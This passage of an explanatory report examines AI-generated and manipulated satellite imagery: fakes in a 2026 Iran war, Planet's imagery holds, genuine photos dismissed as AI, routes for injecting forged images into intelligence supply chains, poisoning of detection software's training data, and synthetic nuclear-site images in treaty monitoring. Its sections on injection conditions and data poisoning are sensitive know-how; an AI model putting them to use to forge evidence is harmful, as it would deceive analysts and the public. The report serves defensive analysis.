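The colourised picture was also much less misleading than the oil fires. Its colours were invented, but a ship really was burning at Konarak.

### Fewer real images to compare with

Planet, which photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, began limiting access to its images early in the war. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) gives the dates. On 6 March Planet announced a four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it stopped the regular supply indefinitely, backdated to about 9 March.

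Planet told customers by email that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" in the area. It would still release individual images for urgent, critical needs or "in the public interest". The company had earlier said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using its images to attack allied forces and civilians. It told customers the circumstances were "extraordinary", according to Al-Monitor (2026).

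Vantor said that the government had not contacted it, but that it already set its own limits on images of parts of the Middle East and did not share images of American bases with the media. US licences for commercial satellites let the government order companies to withhold images, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power, and Planet's email described a voluntary request.

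Lair told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to stop Iran from using the images for targeting, and he doubted that an indefinite delay added any protection. He suspected that the government was embarrassed by what the images showed. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company.

According to a summary by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, The Economist argued that propagandists could now publish fakes with little fear of being exposed quickly. The dates only partly support this. The Tehran Times fake appeared days before Planet's first delay, and CNN published fresh images of damage in Kuwait on 2 March. Fact-checkers then exposed the fake using an old Google image, which Planet's limits did not affect.

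Planet's limits mattered more for fresh damage. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said the limits removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened. Map services may have made this worse. The newsletter Indicator reports that Strick noticed small blurs over water towers and power stations in Kuwait on Apple Maps but not on Google's map.

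Some journalists instead bought images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and others used the free but coarser Sentinel images. The Washington Post used satellite images that Iran had released, showing more than a hundred strikes on American and allied sites. Its reporters laid them over the most recent Planet images they could get and coarser European ones, and concluded that the Iranian images appeared genuine. They also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images did not show. In all, they counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

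The Iranian state, whose newspaper had published a fake in March, had also released apparently genuine images that were much more valuable to reporters. But CJR reports that the Post's reporters could have been fully confident in those images if they had had recent ones from Planet.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

People were already dismissing genuine pictures as AI-generated months before Google Earth's button appeared. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes a case that followed an American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them children. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, some opposition accounts abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic.

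People accused Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza raising money to feed his family, of being AI-generated because the text on his blanket was garbled. Misspelled English is common on cheap textiles, but people had learned to treat it as a sign of AI. PolitiFact describes a similar mistake about a real New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran.

Alimardani and Rigot argue that decades of official lies had led many Iranians to distrust their government before AI gave every side a convenient reason to dismiss evidence. During the June 2025 strikes, some people assumed the government was inventing or exaggerating the deaths until they saw the consequences themselves.

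These examples are all photographs taken from the ground. A genuine satellite image should be easier to defend, because another company's satellite can photograph the same building. Planet's images helped journalists document the damage at the Minab school, where the Pentagon initially disputed American responsibility. If the strike had come a few weeks later, during the indefinite hold, journalists would have had far fewer images to compare.

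Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists worries about more active denial, in which a government facing evidence that it bombed a school publishes a fake image showing tunnels under the ruins or the school intact. The fake might work without convincing many people if it made the real image look like one of two competing claims.

### An audience of ordinary viewers

The people behind all these fakes aimed them at the public, using a press conference or social media, where millions could see the pictures and anyone could check them. View counts do not show how many people believed them. BBC Verify's Copeland reports hundreds of millions of views for false content about the Iran war, but that figure includes both satellite images and AI-generated videos, and the videos may account for most of it.

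There is no public evidence that any of these images deceived an intelligence service. Ukraine's security service publicly rejected the MH17 images, and the US Navy could learn what had happened to its base in Bahrain without relying on a newspaper's picture. Intelligence services rarely admit such mistakes, so the lack of reports is fairly weak evidence. The quality of the fakes is better evidence, because a forger trying to fool trained analysts would be unlikely to leave a Gemini logo in the corner or print gibberish coordinates on the picture.

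## How synthetic images could enter an intelligence supply chain

A forger targeting an intelligence service would want as few people as possible to see the false image. The image would have to reach an analyst during routine work, from a source the analyst already trusts. Such sources are part of the imagery supply chain, which consists of the steps and organisations between the order for a satellite image and the analyst or software that uses it.

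As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone planting a false satellite image in an intelligence service's sources. But the way the supply chain works and past failures of other trusted sources give some idea of the danger.

### A bridge that does not exist

The best-known scenario comes from Todd Myers of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the American government and armed forces. An adversary fools analysts who work with software into reporting that a bridge crosses an important river. Commanders plan a route over the bridge and train their troops for it, but the troops arrive to find no bridge. *The Newest AI-Enabled Weapon* (Tucker, 2019), an article for the news site Defense One, reported Myers' remarks at a conference. His warning prompted the Tacoma experiment.

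Myers also said that China was already using GANs to manipulate scenes "for nefarious reasons" and that this was not classified, but he gave no example. The only Chinese work Tucker describes is 2017 research that used GANs to find roads and bridges in satellite photos, an ordinary use of the technology.

A new bridge is hard to fake. Bridges take months to build, so earlier images should show piers and cranes, and roads have to lead to the bridge on both banks. If a month passed between planning a crossing and making it, Planet's daily images would give the planners roughly 30 chances, minus cloudy days, to see that there was no bridge. They would probably also send someone to check the site.

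Hiding a real change would be easier than inventing one. If a defender blows up a bridge during the night, a false image showing it intact would match existing maps and older images. The forger would hardly need a generative model, because they could put a new date on last week's image.

### Whom the users trust at each stage

Myers' scenario leaves open where the false picture gets in. The answer determines who sees it and who might contradict it.

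| Stage | Whom users trust | What a falsehood there could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking (ordering the image) | Staff who choose what to photograph | If nobody photographs a place, no new image can contradict a false one |
| Sensor | The satellite's builder and operator | Every copy of every image from that satellite |
| Downlink (sending data to the ground) | Operators of ground stations and networks | Every copy of the images in that transmission |
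| Processing | The company or agency that corrects the data | Everyone who uses the processed version, though the raw data may still be right |
| Archive | Whoever stores past images | Comparisons over time, by hiding a real change or inventing one |
| Reseller | The marketplace or distributor | Its own customers, but not people who buy from the operator |
| Open-web source | Whoever posted the image | Anyone who does not trace it to the original |
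| Base map | The map company and its suppliers | Everyone who uses the map, possibly for years |
| Analyst | The analyst, colleagues and their tools | Reports, whose readers may never see the image |
| Detection software | Its developers and their training data | Counts, alerts and coordinates, perhaps without anyone looking at the picture |

A falsehood near the top of the table reaches more people, so more people have a chance to notice it. It may also mislead people on the forger's own side. The US military's deception manual, *JP 3-13.4*, tells commanders to keep track of the false information they create so that their own staff do not mistake it for fact. A state that falsified a large commercial archive would have the same problem, because its allies, and perhaps its own analysts, might buy images from that archive.

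Near the bottom of the table, a conclusion can become separated from the image it was based on. Once an analyst has reported a bridge at certain coordinates, the report can be copied into databases, maps and orders as a line of text. Someone who later doubts that the bridge exists may have no image to examine.

### Owned, contracted and open sources

NGA uses all of these sources. In *Testimony of VADM Frank D Whitworth*, the agency's director told Congress that its staff order images from both government and commercial satellites. A government satellite has the shortest supply chain because the same government orders, receives and processes the image. An outsider's most realistic way to deceive that government is to put something fake on the ground.

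Commercial satellites bring more organisations into the chain, but their images are unclassified, so governments can share them. Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) gives an example from late 2025, when China said debris had hit its space station. NGA used a commercial contract to confirm this within hours and could show others the damage.

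According to SpaceNews, satellite image companies that want government contracts must demonstrate tight control of their suppliers, strong cybersecurity and careful vetting of customers. They deliver each image with a record of its sensor, time and handling, and they forbid customers to resell it. These measures make it harder for an outsider to insert a fake image, but they help much less if the forger is the company itself or a government that can give it orders.

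NGA buys conclusions as well as images. ExecutiveGov describes Luno, a $500 million programme under which companies supply finished products, such as lists of what has changed at a site, instead of raw images. According to *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors*, the agency is opening more of its programmes to private suppliers. If one of them reports new construction at a port, NGA relies on that company's choice of images and its software. NGA could presumably ask to see the images, but checking them would use up some of the time saved by buying finished products.

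Open sources, such as social media, free archives and public maps, usually come with no contract and often no record of handling. Myers was especially worried about them. He thought a handful of expertly manipulated data sets in the open image supply could "create havoc", and asked his audience to imagine someone infiltrating Google Maps.

A supplier can alter images before a publisher receives them, as happened with Google Earth's images of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. The Dutch defence ministry told the Federation of American Scientists that an old law required companies to obscure military and royal sites on aerial photographs. Google's supplier therefore blurred the base before handing over the images. The blur deceived nobody, and the base could be seen elsewhere. Arms Control Wonk (2014) found it blurred on Google and partly blacked out on Bing, but fully visible on the Russian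 service Yandex.

### SalamPix and the news agencies

The closest documented case of a trusted supply chain passing on AI fakes involves news photographs, not satellite images. According to DW, the Iranian agency SalamPix supplied pictures to the French agency Abaca Press. Abaca passed them to three picture agencies in Germany, dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago Images, and one picture reached the magazine Der Spiegel this way. In early March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran from its database because it suspected that AI had manipulated some of them. The broadcaster RTL then found that it had published three. DW had also used SalamPix pictures.

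Some of the fakes were crude. An image of a supposed missile strike in Tehran included writing in no known language, and a supposed gunman wore mismatched shoes. DW also found typical AI errors in a SalamPix picture of a protest in November 2022, so fakes may have been in agency databases for years.

The newsrooms missed the errors because each organisation relied on the one before it. German law has an "agency privilege", which generally allows media outlets to rely on what their news agencies deliver. Checking everything would also be impractical, since DW receives about 140,000 agency images a day. An editor who saw the same picture at dpa, ddp and Imago might have thought that three agencies vouched for it, although all three got it from Abaca.

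An intelligence service is better protected against fake images than a newsroom. It can order another image of the same airfield the next day, while nobody can photograph a street protest again after it ends. It also gets far more data with each satellite image than a newsroom gets with a photograph, and its analysts may have studied the same few sites for years.

Secrecy could make fakes harder to correct in intelligence work than in the news, though. The photo agencies sent out "kill notices" telling customers to stop using SalamPix pictures, and several outlets publicly corrected their articles. An intelligence service that discovers a bad image may struggle to find every report and database that used it, especially if it shared the report with allies. DW does not report who made the fakes or why, so the case is evidence that a trusted supply chain can fail, but not that a state deliberately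 caused the failure.

### Decoys and wrong maps

A state can mislead foreign analysts by changing what satellites photograph instead of altering the images. A few days before the 2026 war on Iran, American warplanes parked in southern Israel to attract Iran's attention, while Israel prepared its own jets at a base in the north. A senior Israeli defence official described this in NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), which adds that Iran was perhaps watching through Chinese satellite images. Any images of the American planes would have been authentic, but the planes were placed there to lead Iran to a false conclusion.

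Iran did something similar with fake equipment. According to Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets*, the Revolutionary Guards set up launch sites in the desert with missile launchers made of fibreglass and wood, and added materials that reflected radar as a real missile would. Ynet cites American press reports that Israeli and American jets struck such sites more than once. This account is second-hand, but the technique is common. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on runways. According to War on the Rocks, Ukraine has moved from simple decoys to ones built to fool several kinds of sensor.

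A good decoy, such as a fibreglass launcher, has a big advantage over a false image because it appears in every satellite's pictures. An analyst who doubts the first picture and buys another from a different company will see the decoy again. A false image affects only the people who receive it, and the same check would expose it.

A decoy takes materials and labour, and its builder needs control of the ground it stands on. A state that wanted to provoke a crisis between two neighbours could not build dummy launchers on their bases, but it could forge an image showing launchers there. False images are therefore most useful for places the forger cannot reach, while decoys are usually the better choice on its own territory.

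Falsified maps also reach many people at once. Israel has replaced several military sites on its official map with fake farms and deserts, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A false map can last longer than a false image because people use maps to look up things they do not expect to change.

A wrong map can spread widely even when no one means to deceive. In May 1999, for example, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had taken for a Yugoslav military supply office. According to the Department of Defense's *Transcript* of a briefing three days later, most of the people involved had used a 1997 map that showed the embassy at its old address, in another part of the city, and an unidentified building at the place NATO bombed.

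According to a CIA statement, the Pentagon's long process for checking targets missed the mistake mainly because none of the databases had the embassy's correct location. Those databases belonged to the Defense Intelligence Agency, NGA's predecessor and the American command in Europe. Like the German picture agencies, they looked like separate sources but contained the same error.

### What a successful injection needs

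In *JP 3-13.4*, a deception works in three steps: the target sees the false evidence, believes it, and then does something that helps the deceiver. The manual insists on the last step, because an enemy who believes a falsehood but takes no action has not helped anyone. For a false satellite image, this leads to three conditions:

- **Entry.** The image reaches a source that the target uses for the decision in question.
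- **Agreement.** It fits the target's other sources and its past images of the place.
- **Survival.** Nobody exposes it before the target decides.

For a synthetic image to enter the supply chain, the file has to get into an archive, an analyst has to open it rather than one of the many other images of the same place, and the important detail has to make it into the report. The manual uses the word "filter" for any point where someone combines, summarises or interprets information on its way to the decision maker. For example, a commander who reads only that "activity at the airfield is normal" will not learn about six forged aircraft in the image.

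A satellite image is rarely the only evidence, so it is difficult to make a fake agree with everything else. Six extra fighters would need fuel and crews, would generate radio traffic, and should also appear in radar satellite images. The manual calls anything that contradicts the story a "competing observable", and expects the deceiver to find and deal with these beforehand. It also recommends using far more true indicators than false ones. An edited image almost automatically meets this recommendation, since the runway, the hangars and most of the aircraft are real. War on the Rocks cites an old rule of deception that it is far easier to strengthen what an enemy already believes than to change the enemy's mind.

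How long a fake must go undetected depends on what it shows. A fake bridge must go undetected for the weeks between planning a crossing and making it. A fake mobile missile launcher might need to go undetected for only an hour, and the previous day's image of an empty field does not contradict it, because launchers move.

The independence of checks matters more than their number. Suppose any one check would miss a certain fake 30% of the time. The chance that the fake passes n independent checks is 0.3<sup>n</sup>, which is 9% for two checks and less than 3% for three. If all three checks draw on the same falsified archive, they amount to one check, roughly as happened with the Belgrade databases, and the chance stays at about 30%.

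The forger also needs to know whether the image worked, but may never learn whether an analyst opened it. Building a military plan on the fake would therefore be risky. With physical decoys, the deceiver can watch whether enemy aircraft come to bomb them.

A forgery could succeed without meeting all these conditions if it made an adversary doubt its own intelligence. The manual lists this as an aim, and it distinguishes deceptions that make an enemy certain and wrong from those that leave the enemy confused. A service that found one forged image in a trusted archive might have to recheck thousands of genuine ones, and might hesitate over a true warning. Discovery would not ruin such an operation, and might even be its purpose. The CyberWire's *AI, misinformation, and the future of cybersecurity* makes a related argument about public fakes, that an attacker can damage the credibility of satellite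 data without touching a satellite.

### Three kinds of target

A major power is the hardest to deceive. NGA can draw on its own country's satellites and those of several companies, so a fake in one commercial feed would have to match the other satellites' images. NGA also employs more than 15,000 specialists at over 200 sites in 20 countries, according to its written testimony (NGA, 2026). Its huge archive includes more than 290 petabytes of data in Amazon's cloud, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025).

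But somebody has to make the comparison. The Minab school that an American missile hit had once been part of a military base. According to Just Security, the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and got its own entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. Public satellite images showed these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as part of the base, and officers reportedly worked out the strike coordinates without checking a current image.

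Outdated data may have caused the strike, according to preliminary findings from the military's investigation (The New York Times, 2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Nobody had planted the false entry, but it survived for about ten years or more in one of the world's best-equipped intelligence systems, although a glance at a recent image would have exposed it. A forger would probably have the best chance of deceiving a major power by targeting a site that nobody is watching closely, just before a hurried decision.

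A state that buys all its images is easier to deceive, because the seller controls what it sees. The Netherlands has been close to this position. Its defence ministry has a four-year contract with Airbus, which Breaking Defense says includes optical images, radar and elevation data. Radar and optical images are good checks on each other against a decoy or a bad sensor, but much weaker checks if someone has tampered with Airbus's platform, since both come through it.

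The government of the seller's country could insert fake images most easily, and could time them for when the buyer had no other supplier. But a company caught selling forged images would lose customers everywhere, so a government would probably reserve forgery for a war. Withholding images is simpler and does less damage to the company, as Planet's restrictions in the Middle East showed. Buyers already act on the fear of losing access. NL Times reports that the Netherlands plans to have four radar satellites of its own so that it depends less on the United States. The satellites would also give it a source of images that no foreign company could edit.

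The third target is a system that acts on software detections without waiting for a person. A fake image has to go undetected only until the software responds, perhaps a few seconds, so only the checks that the designers built in can catch it in time. Software can also make mistakes that people would not. Tucker mentions research in which small stickers on a stop sign, barely noticeable to drivers, confused machine vision.

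AI models now do large parts of NGA's image analysis, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, though this does not mean they make decisions on their own. Breaking Defense reports that the agency attaches an automatic notice to machine-made intelligence products so that readers know what part the software played. The notice does not tell readers whether the image given to the software was genuine. Christopher Scolese, as director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, said in a statement (NRO, 2026) that his agency had to be able to verify its models' predictions and understand how the models reached them.

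The danger depends mostly on what the system does after a detection. If it sends another satellite to take a closer look, a fake wastes a little satellite time before the second image exposes it. If it raises an alert, people may move forces before a second image arrives. The worst case would be a weapon that fired on a single detection, but there is no public evidence of one that relies on satellite images alone.

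### Corrupting the training data

Someone could also attack detection software through its training data. The software learns from labelled examples, so altered images or labels can cause it to make errors. If enough training images of a certain type of launcher were labelled "lorry", the software might make the same mistake with genuine images from a government's own satellites. Records of where those images came from would not reveal the problem.

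Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, raised this at the 2019 conference. "If you get to the data, you can get to the model," he said, adding that the Pentagon had a strong programme to protect its data. He was speaking generally and did not describe an attack on satellite software.

This route is slow and uncertain. The forger has to guess which data the developers will use, then wait months or years for them to train a model and start using it. A few bad examples may have no effect. Kaiser and colleagues, who trained networks on inaccurate OpenStreetMap labels, found that a large number of training examples could make up for the errors. But those errors were accidental, so the finding may not hold for a forger who makes the same error every time.

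Developers can test a finished model on images that they took and labelled themselves. This should catch a general drop in accuracy, but it could easily miss a fault that affects one rare object, especially if the test set contains few examples of it. Public training data is the obvious weak point, because anyone can study it and some of it accepts contributions from strangers. But there is no publicly confirmed case of either corrupted training data or injection in satellite intelligence.

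### How likely is it?

NGA has taken the possibility seriously since at least 2019. A spokesperson told the science magazine Cosmos that AI-manipulated satellite images could be a "meaningful" threat to national security, because anything that causes confusion or weakens trust hurts decision-makers. Mark Andress, then the agency's chief information officer, made the threat of fake images one of its top cybersecurity priorities. In Breaking Defense's *NGA working with NRO to target satellite imagery ‘deep fakes’*, he said NGA did "significant vetting" before accepting an image. A team of engineers certified images and their metadata, including those from foreign partners, and the agency was developing screening software with the National Reconnaissance Office.

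These measures show that officials worry about fakes, but not that anyone has tried to inject one. NGA has not published how many suspicious images its vetting has caught, if any. Its officials have some incentive to describe the threat as serious. Myers said defeating such fakes was possible but expensive, because "for every collect, you have to have a duplicate collect" from a different source. He said the biggest problem was funding.

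Sanjeev Kumar Srivastava, who teaches geospatial analysis at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, thinks the same duplication makes the threat small. Governments and large companies already collect images from many sources, he told Cosmos, and "modifying images from all sources will be almost impossible". A country could falsify data from its own satellites, but others would notice when they compared it with their own.

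Srivastava's argument is convincing for a place that many satellites photograph and many people study, but a forger only has to change the images that the target looks at before deciding. In Belgrade the sources shared an error, and in Minab reportedly nobody looked at the right image. The argument is therefore strongest as advice to consult second sources routinely, because they make injection very hard only for a service that does so.

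Frank Backes, who heads an organisation through which space companies share information about threats, told SpaceNews that falsified satellite imagery "hasn't become a common norm by any means", though he did not say it had never happened. He is better placed than most people to hear of incidents. But he was talking about false satellite images in general, and a company that found a forged image in its archive would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

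Intelligence services also have reasons to stay silent, so the lack of confirmed cases proves little by itself. Still, seven years have passed since Myers described Chinese manipulation as already under way, and no example appears to have emerged from a leak, trial or declassified report. Injection of fake images is probably rare and may never have worked.

Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists doubts that fake satellite images "on their own" are likely to start wars or influence targeting. But states trying to deceive an adversary seldom rely on one piece of false evidence. According to Ynet, the United States and Israel accompanied their decoys before the war with public talk of progress in negotiations and staged movements of armoured vehicles. A forged image would be most useful in an operation like that, where it would appear to confirm the other evidence.

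## Synthetic images of nuclear sites and treaty monitoring

Countries that agree to limit nuclear weapons need ways to check on one another, and satellite images are among the most important. A fake image could make a country appear to be violating a treaty when it isn't. It could also help a country that is violating one, by hiding its activities or by making genuine images easier to dismiss.

### Inspectors and outside observers

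The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2023 it acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images and carried out 3,136 field verifications. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) explains that IAEA analysts use the images to plan inspections, look for undeclared construction, and compare a site's layout with what the country has reported. They can also use the steam from a plant's cooling towers to help estimate how much nuclear material the plant uses or produces.

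The agency also accepts images from others. Its statute asks member states to share information they think would help, and some investigations of undeclared nuclear activity began with an outside tip. A government could therefore send the IAEA a false image directly, without breaking into a supply chain. Parada and colleagues warn that states could forge images to implicate other states or to conceal their own activities. They add that the agency does not accept outside information without checking it. Its checks range from comparison with its own data to what Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the agency, called "google searches and common sense".

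Private citizens monitor nuclear sites too. In slides on the subject, Glaser traces the idea to a 1958 book on disarmament with a chapter called "Inspection by the People". The slides also reproduce an article from The Economist about Decker Eveleth, a student who searched satellite images of China's empty plains in 2021 and found 120 missile silos under construction. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, says outside researchers found 320 silos in total that year and US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the discoveries.

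Governments often cannot show the public their evidence. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. President Eisenhower had strong evidence from a spy satellite that this was wrong, but could not mention it because the satellite was secret. Commercial images avoid this problem because anyone can buy and examine them, but they settle an argument only if people believe they are genuine.

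A fake silo field, like the fake bridge in Myers' scenario, would be easy to check against other images, since even free Sentinel-2 images would show empty desert. Small, brief events are harder to check. For example, an Airbus image from 9 June 2025 shows a truck carrying 18 containers outside a tunnel at Isfahan, Iran. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iran likely transferred highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the June strikes* (2026) argues that the containers probably held highly enriched uranium, and that Iran could have moved up to 540 kilograms of it, possibly its whole stock.

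Nothing suggests that this image is false, but it would be hard to verify. A 15-metre truck is only 30 pixels long at half a metre per pixel, and it has left, so nobody can photograph it there again. Inspectors could not easily check either. In November 2025 the head of the IAEA said that inspectors had returned to many undamaged Iranian facilities, but that Iran still had to allow full inspections, including at the sites attacked in June (IAEA, 2025).

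Satellites may have to replace inspectors elsewhere as well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, was due to expire in February 2026 with no option for renewal. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose an interim agreement that both sides would verify by satellite. Each country would open its silo doors as a satellite passed over, mark its mobile launchers for the other to count, and perhaps uncover the warheads on its missiles. Neither side could distinguish real warheads from dummies in the images, but each could establish a maximum number.

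The two powers would presumably rely mostly on their own satellites, which are hard for outsiders to tamper with. Morić and Korda suggest that an informal version could also include countries such as India and Pakistan. Some of its members might depend more on commercial images, as the public would.

### Generating a nuclear power plant

In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, Tuong Vy Nguyen, Alexander Glaser and Felix Biessmann tested how easily someone could generate images of nuclear sites. The paper appeared online in 2024, but the team had presented it in Vienna in May 2023, so the models are older than the publication date suggests.

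There are only about 400 nuclear power plants in the world. The team collected 202 usable images of 185 of them, after removing blurred or poor-quality ones. This filtering probably excluded some of the plants that governments most want to hide. The team also made a tiny second collection by rotating one picture of the Neckarwestheim plant in Germany and zooming in and out.

They used these images to adapt Stable Diffusion in two ways. DreamBooth retrains the model's main network to associate a chosen word with the pictured object. Textual Inversion learns a new "word", a list of numbers that steers the model towards the object, without changing that network. The team could then ask for the plant in winter, in a desert or at night. DreamBooth was especially good at reproducing Neckarwestheim's distinctive features. It did this better with fewer training images, because those images contained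 fewer differences between plants.

Measuring the results was harder. There were too few real images for a reliable FID score, so the team used the Inception Score, which needs no real images for comparison:

IS = exp(E[D<sub>KL</sub>(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

Recognition software estimates the probability p(y|x) that each image x belongs to each category y. The average of these probabilities over all the images is p(y), and D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much p(y|x) differs from p(y). The score is high if the software assigns each image to one category with high probability and the images fall into many categories.

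The score is poorly suited to pictures of nuclear plants. If every image clearly showed the same kind of plant, p(y|x) and p(y) would be almost identical and the score would be close to 1, the lowest possible. In the team's test, the real images scored 3.12, while fakes of Neckarwestheim made with Textual Inversion scored 4.06. The team concluded that the field needed better measures and that people should judge the images.

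Their test with people, described earlier, used images of 21 ordinary kinds of American land use, not nuclear plants. Only four people took part, and each image was judged only once. The test is therefore weak evidence about how convincing a fake nuclear site would be.

### A fictional plant for a practice exercise

*Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) describes a more controllable method from the same project. The researchers wanted images of an invented site for a tabletop exercise in which participants would judge whether the site's owner was keeping an agreement. The organisers would know the right answer, which they often would not with a real site.

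The team started with Unity, software for making video games. It placed plain 3D models of a reactor, cooling towers, chimneys and other buildings on a grid, usually in less than a second, and could produce a new layout each time. The team could then choose the time of day, the cloud cover and the satellite's viewing angle, and change how busy the plant looked by adding cars to the car park or steam to the cooling towers.

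The result looked like a video game, so the team extracted its outlines, a depth map or a sketch and used these to guide a diffusion model. They controlled the season and surroundings with text, and could take the colours from a real satellite image. The model tended to lose small details such as cars and steam. This was a serious problem because those details were the evidence of activity, so the team copied them from the game-like image into the finished one.

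Some images still looked wrong, with overly simple streets, lopsided buildings, and sometimes inconsistent shadows. When the team gave the words "fall" or "winter" too much weight, the model drew the background as if photographed from near the ground, probably because its training data contained few satellite images.

An exercise like this could also show how often satellites need to photograph a site. Suppose trucks spend two hours loading at the plant. One picture a day, taken at a random time, has about an 8% chance of showing them, whereas satellites passing every 20 minutes would photograph them about six times if the sky were clear. For this, Hoster and colleagues still needed to produce image sequences that followed real satellite orbits, simulate the loss of detail from distance and weather, and make infrared and radar versions. The paper describes how to make the materials but does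 not report that anyone held the exercise.

### How real the plants look to people

Most of the same researchers ran a much larger test in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*. They collected more than 30,000 ratings from online workers. In about half of these ratings, workers scored how realistic an image of a nuclear plant looked on a scale from 1 to 5. "With layout" means that a picture from the game engine guided the model.

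| Images | Average human rating | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real plants | 3.75 | 3.09 |
| Textual Inversion | 3.50 | 3.04 |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 3.45 | 2.76 |
| DreamBooth | 3.21 | 3.48 |
| DreamBooth with layout | 3.02 | 3.98 |
| Textual Inversion with layout | 2.29 | 3.91 |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion with layout | 2.29 | 5.05 |

The best fakes came close to the real images. The Inception Score was misleading here, since it was highest for images that people found among the least realistic. Its correlation with the human ratings was −0.91.

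The unmodified model's score of 3.45 is misleading because its images often did not show the plant from above, and the workers were not asked to consider this. Controlling the layout made every model's images less convincing, which matters more for treaty monitoring because a forger who wants to accuse a country needs an image of a particular plant, not just any plausible one.

The models were also poor at showing the same plant consistently across images. Workers rated whether four images from one model showed the same facility, with 5 meaning identical. Average ratings ranged from 2.4 to 2.9, and the highest was for DreamBooth without any layout. The researchers suspected that image quality had influenced the ratings or that the instructions were unclear.

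No published test seems to have asked trained nuclear analysts to tell synthetic images of nuclear sites from real ones. The project planned interviews and hands-on exercises with people who use satellite data, according to the German Foundation for Peace Research's *Citizen-based Monitoring for Peace & Security in the Era of Synthetic Media* (2022). The three publications listed there don't report the results, but the list is incomplete.

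### Practice for analysts and software

Synthetic images could ease a shortage of training data for software that detects nuclear activity. Parada and colleagues note that there are few past examples, that some images are too sensitive to share, and that experts have to label the rest by hand. A game engine could automatically label the images it generates because it already stores the location of each reactor.

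Human analysts also need practice. Korda writes that they can take years to learn where to look and what to look for, and that images can be too expensive for individual researchers. Most experts outside government, including Korda, taught themselves. More than 250 people applied to a training course that Korda's team held in June 2026. A teacher could use synthetic images to show students the same plant when idle and busy, or with and without a suspicious new building.

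Students and software trained on synthetic images risk learning what the images' makers expect a nuclear site to look like. Hoster and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their 3D models, their reference photograph and the diffusion model's training data. The bias matters most for secret sites. A power plant has obvious cooling towers, but Glaser's examples include Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, which is underground, and a possible enrichment plant near Pyongyang. Software trained on textbook power plants would do little to help find either.

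The project's papers do not report training software on synthetic images of nuclear plants and testing it on real ones. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a report on a workshop with outside experts, recommends experimenting with synthetic training data while checking how well it works in real situations. It also recommends that the agency develop its own tests for software that analyses satellite images.

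### Which warnings depend on image quality

Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann warned that almost anyone could now generate fake satellite images on a large scale. For specific nuclear sites, this was an exaggeration then, because their models could not reliably reproduce a chosen layout. It is much closer to the truth now. Newer models follow maps more accurately, and editing a real image removes the need to reproduce the layout because the plant is already in the picture. Korda's fake silo took only a short instruction. But making thousands of fakes matters little in a treaty dispute, because a single convincing accusation could be enough.

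Commercial satellite images are becoming sharper, which weakens the argument by Hoster and colleagues that low resolution helps forgers. According to Korda, the best affordable commercial images showed details of about one metre sixteen years ago, while several companies now offer 25 centimetres or better.

The tabletop exercise did not include radar images, infrared images or a series of pictures that agree with one another, and a forger would probably need these to deceive a well-equipped agency. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the ability to use radar, thermal and multispectral satellite data as one of the agency's 17 top priorities for outside support. The IAEA wants these data to detect more nuclear activity, but they would also make a fake colour picture easier to contradict.

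### Which depend on how the image arrives

Better image generators matter more when a government gives the IAEA a picture than when the agency orders one itself from a satellite company, because a forger would have to tamper with the company's delivery. The agency can check a building in a government's picture by ordering a new image, but it can check a truck that left months ago only if another satellite photographed the site on the same day. It can also ask to visit the site, but a country that refuses will look guilty even if the picture is fake.

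There appears to be no public report of anyone sending the IAEA a synthetic satellite image. The agency is aware of the risk, and the workshop report suggests using specially trained AI models and fact-checking tools against deepfakes in general. The agency's 2026 priorities list no capability specifically for authenticating satellite images, but it may already have one, because the document covers only areas where it wants outside help.

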